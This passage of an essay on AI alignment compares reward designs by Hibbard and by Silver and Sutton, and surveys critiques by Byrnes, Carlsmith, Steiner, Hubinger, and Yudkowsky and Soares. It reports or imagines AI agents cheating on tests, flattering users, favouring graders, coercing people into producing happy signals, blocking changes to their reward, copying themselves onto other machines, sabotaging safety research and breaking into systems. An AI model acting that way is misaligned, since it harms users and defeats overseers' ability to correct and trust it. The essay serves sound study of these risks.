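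Silver went further in a podcast, discussing an AI whose overall goal was to support human well-being and which understood people's "distress signals and their happiness signals". He said that if it began making so many paperclips that people became distressed, it would change its combination of rewards and stop. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that making such a system safe would take an enormous amount of research.

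This is strikingly similar to what Hibbard proposed in 2001 and revised in 2004, although the two designs differ in several respects.

| | Hibbard | Silver and Sutton |
|---|---|---|
| Signals from people | Faces, voices and body language | Any measurable signal, including reported satisfaction; in Silver's remarks, distress and happiness |
| Goal | Always human happiness | Whatever the user asks for; in Silver's remarks, human well-being |
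| Whose interests count | Everyone's, with the dead counted as maximally unhappy | Mainly the user's |
| How the reward changes | Fixed in 2001; from 2004, the recogniser keeps learning from people's agreement | A network keeps adjusting it to the user's feedback |
| Protection against bad trade-offs | Extra weight for unhappiness and for the long term | Left to the user's feedback |

Silver and Sutton's design is closest to Hibbard's 2004 version. In both, one process learns from people what to reward and another learns how to earn the reward. Hibbard had thought more about whose happiness should count and how to add it up. Silver and Sutton's design is more flexible. It is also more practical, since a company could build a modest version for a fitness app.

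Byrnes replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful AI will probably consist of reinforcement learning agents, but expects this design to produce something like a sociopath, which cooperates only while that benefits it. An agent rewarded for steps could attach the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise on pain of death. If the reward depends on signals of happiness and distress, the agent could force or modify people to give more signals of happiness and fewer of distress, which is the same error Hibbard admitted to in 2012.

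Byrnes thinks the friendliness of today's language models offers little reassurance about such agents. A language model learns to predict human text and then produces similar text, so it picks up human habits of kindness without needing a reason to be kind. An agent that learns mainly from rewards treats human kindness only as a fact about people. It may learn that people queue politely for ice cream, but it will join the queue only if that serves a goal it already has. He argues that humans differ because they have innate social drives, which nobody yet knows how to write into a reward function.

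One defence of Silver and Sutton is that their reward can change, so no single version has to be safe forever. Byrnes imagines a system that can combine a hundred signals in different proportions, guided by a person pressing "good" and "bad" buttons. He calls the range of possible combinations a "snake pit" and argues that choosing among them cleverly doesn't help if every one is dangerous to maximise.

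His argument is too hasty, because the defence requires only that the agent does little harm before the next adjustment, not that any combination is safe to maximise completely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about repeatedly updating a proxy supports this in principle, as long as each update covers what currently matters most. A fitness app that rewarded steps on Monday could detect by Friday that its user was exhausted and start rewarding sleep.

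The defence is weaker if the agent can foresee the adjustments. If it has come to want whatever its current reward measures, it has a reason to prevent anyone from changing the reward, as Yudkowsky warned Hibbard in 2002. Silver and Sutton suggest in a footnote that the overall objective could instead be described as getting good feedback from the user. An agent that wanted this wouldn't mind the adjustments, but it would have a reason to control the user. Byrnes adds that lowering the reward afterwards is too late for some actions, such as an agent copying itself to another company's computers.

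Feedback can also reward the wrong behaviour, even when nobody is planning anything. Users who tried the GPT-4o update of April 2025 before its release seemed to like it, so a reward that adapted to their satisfaction would have encouraged the update's flattery. OpenAI could undo the update because the model had no way to prevent this.

Byrnes considers limiting the agent to short-term rewards, such as the user's fitness over the next hour. This would give the agent less reason to seize power, but also stop it from making the long-term plans that Silver and Sutton hope for. He notes that Silver and Sutton welcome effective strategies that humans don't understand, whereas Silver's colleagues at DeepMind who work on a safety method called MONA want to avoid them.

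Byrnes expects companies to make good progress for a long time by training an agent, watching what it does and changing the reward if it misbehaves. He thinks this will fail abruptly once agents can plan well enough to anticipate it. In a comment below his essay, he guessed that o3's dishonesty was a minor fault that AI companies would correct very soon without new ideas. More than a year later, METR still found plenty of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol. Either the fault was harder to correct than Byrnes thought or OpenAI did not try hard enough. In both cases, trial and error is hard to rely on even before agents become clever enough to defeat it.

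### How exact a proxy has to be

The objections to Barnett and to Silver and Sutton rely on the assumption that a nearly right objective can still lead to a terrible result. Whether it does depends on what kind of error remains in the objective.

In the earlier example, 100 units go to two features, a and b, and true utility is √a + √b. Splitting the units equally gives the best result, 14.1. A system that maximises a proxy with b at 90% of its correct weight loses about 0.1% of the achievable utility. It loses 5% if the proxy gives b half the correct weight, and 29% if the proxy ignores b. Weights therefore don't have to be very exact, at least when each extra unit of a feature is worth less than the one before.

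Now suppose the proxy has both weights right but accepts a worthless imitation of b, and one unit of resources makes 100 units of the imitation. The system spends about 99 of its 100 units on imitations and loses 93% of the achievable utility. This is the smiling-faces problem again, and correct weights don't prevent it. In this example, a mistake about what counts as b does far more damage than a mistake about how much b matters, provided the system can find and make the thing it wrongly counts.

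In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out an uncomfortable consequence of the fragility of value. If slightly different values lead to completely different futures when optimised to the extreme, the same should apply to differences between humans. Two people who get along well might each regard the other's ideal universe as nearly worthless. Readers who accept this should worry about giving unlimited power to any single person's values, as well as to a machine's. Finding it implausible is a reason to doubt that AI values must match human ones so closely.

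In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), Carlsmith considers AIs that nobody asks to optimise the universe. He points out that image models make mistakes no person would make, yet can still be reliable enough for practical use, even on pictures unlike their training data. He suggests that AIs with alien motivations might be similar. This is plausible for many uses, but the fooling images show that a classifier's strange mistakes are rare only until somebody looks for them. A capable agent may look for such mistakes in its own objective simply by searching for a better plan.

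Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs turning down chances to take power if they are smarter than humans and have strange drives. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that this might work, but shares their alarm at having to try it. If people try it with early systems, he wants them to move quickly to a safer arrangement.

AI researcher David Krueger commented on Barnett's post that the same imperfect values might be safe in a chatbot but dangerous in a robot, because the robot has many more ways to exploit the difference between its values and people's. How accurate a proxy needs to be can therefore depend on the system that uses it.

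How much information a superintelligence would need also depends on what its designers ask for. One of Barnett's critics guessed that it would need far less to be *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off, than to behave like a trustworthy person. Carrying out humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, would require far more than either. The critic thought that even corrigibility would require a very large amount of information, and worried that training for competence would work against corrigibility.

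All of these arguments depend on there being something definite for the proxy to match. Charlie Steiner doubts this in *Reducing Goodhart* (2022), a series of posts. People act inconsistently, change their minds and describe their values differently depending on who asks. An observer can explain the same behaviour with several models of what a person wants, and there may be nothing in the person's head that makes one of them correct. On this view, the gap between the proxy and the true goal may have no exact size. Steiner suggests comparing different reasonable models of a person's values and treating sharp disagreement between them as a warning.

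This doubt is reasonable, and it affects the debate over GPT-4. Some participants used "human values" to mean what people say they want when asked, while others meant what people would want after much more reflection. A language model could closely match what people say without anyone knowing whether it matched what they would want after that reflection.

Even without one true target, almost any reasonable account of what people want would reject a galaxy filled with molecular smiling faces. Steiner's approach seems most useful for failures like this, where the reasonable models agree. It gives less guidance about Hibbard's modified people, who might be satisfied with their lives and approve of what the machine had done to them. As with reward model ensembles, the models being compared can also all share the same mistake.

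### What researchers worry about now

In November 2025, Evan Hubinger, the lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization* and now a researcher at Anthropic, published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He thinks current language models are mostly quite well aligned. He treats outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and says people have not yet faced the hard version of it, since they can still usually read what a model did and tell whether it was good.

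If people can reliably recognise a bad result, they can correct a wrong objective after seeing what it leads to. The serious difficulty begins when they can't, for example because a model's plan depends on science that no human understands. Human approval then becomes a proxy for quality, much as smiles were a proxy for happiness. Hubinger's version keeps the core of the old argument but doesn't depend on anyone choosing a silly objective.

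The events of 2026 mostly support him. Investigators could follow the reasoning of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so the agents were not too clever for people to judge. But people did not judge them in time, and even afterwards the investigators relied on AI systems to classify the agents' motives. Oversight can fail because people have too much of the agents' reasoning to read, long before that reasoning becomes too difficult to understand.

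Yudkowsky and Soares now think the main danger is that an AI system will not end up wanting what its developers trained it to want. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they say this will happen because companies grow AI systems instead of designing them. One of their comparisons is the human taste for sweetness, which people now satisfy with artificial sweeteners. They argue that a superintelligence with similarly odd tastes would use the world's resources to satisfy them, and people would die as a side effect.

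On this account, choosing a better objective would not help much, because the machine would not adopt it. Soares had said for some time that most of the problem lies in pointing a powerful mind at any target at all, and much less in choosing the target. The machine could still fill a galaxy with smiling faces, but only because it happened to have learned a preference for something shaped like a smile, which is a wrongly learned objective under the working test.

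The number of possible goals does not by itself establish Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion. Most directions in which someone could fire a gun would miss the target, but that is little evidence that a person who is aiming will miss. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also need to show that developers aim badly and won't get to correct their aim after the first serious miss. Current systems offer some evidence of bad aim, the best example being the Anthropic model that learned to cheat on programming tests and then tried to sabotage safety research.

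The incidents of 2026 are weaker evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view. Faulty rewards had probably taught OpenAI's agents to cheat, and the o3 model that Højmark and colleagues trained favoured the grader. A system that pursues its score too keenly has learned something quite close to its training objective, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares predict preferences that nobody could have guessed from that objective. Neither case tests their claim that the first serious failure would leave no chance to try again, because OpenAI was able to contain its agents and study what they had done.
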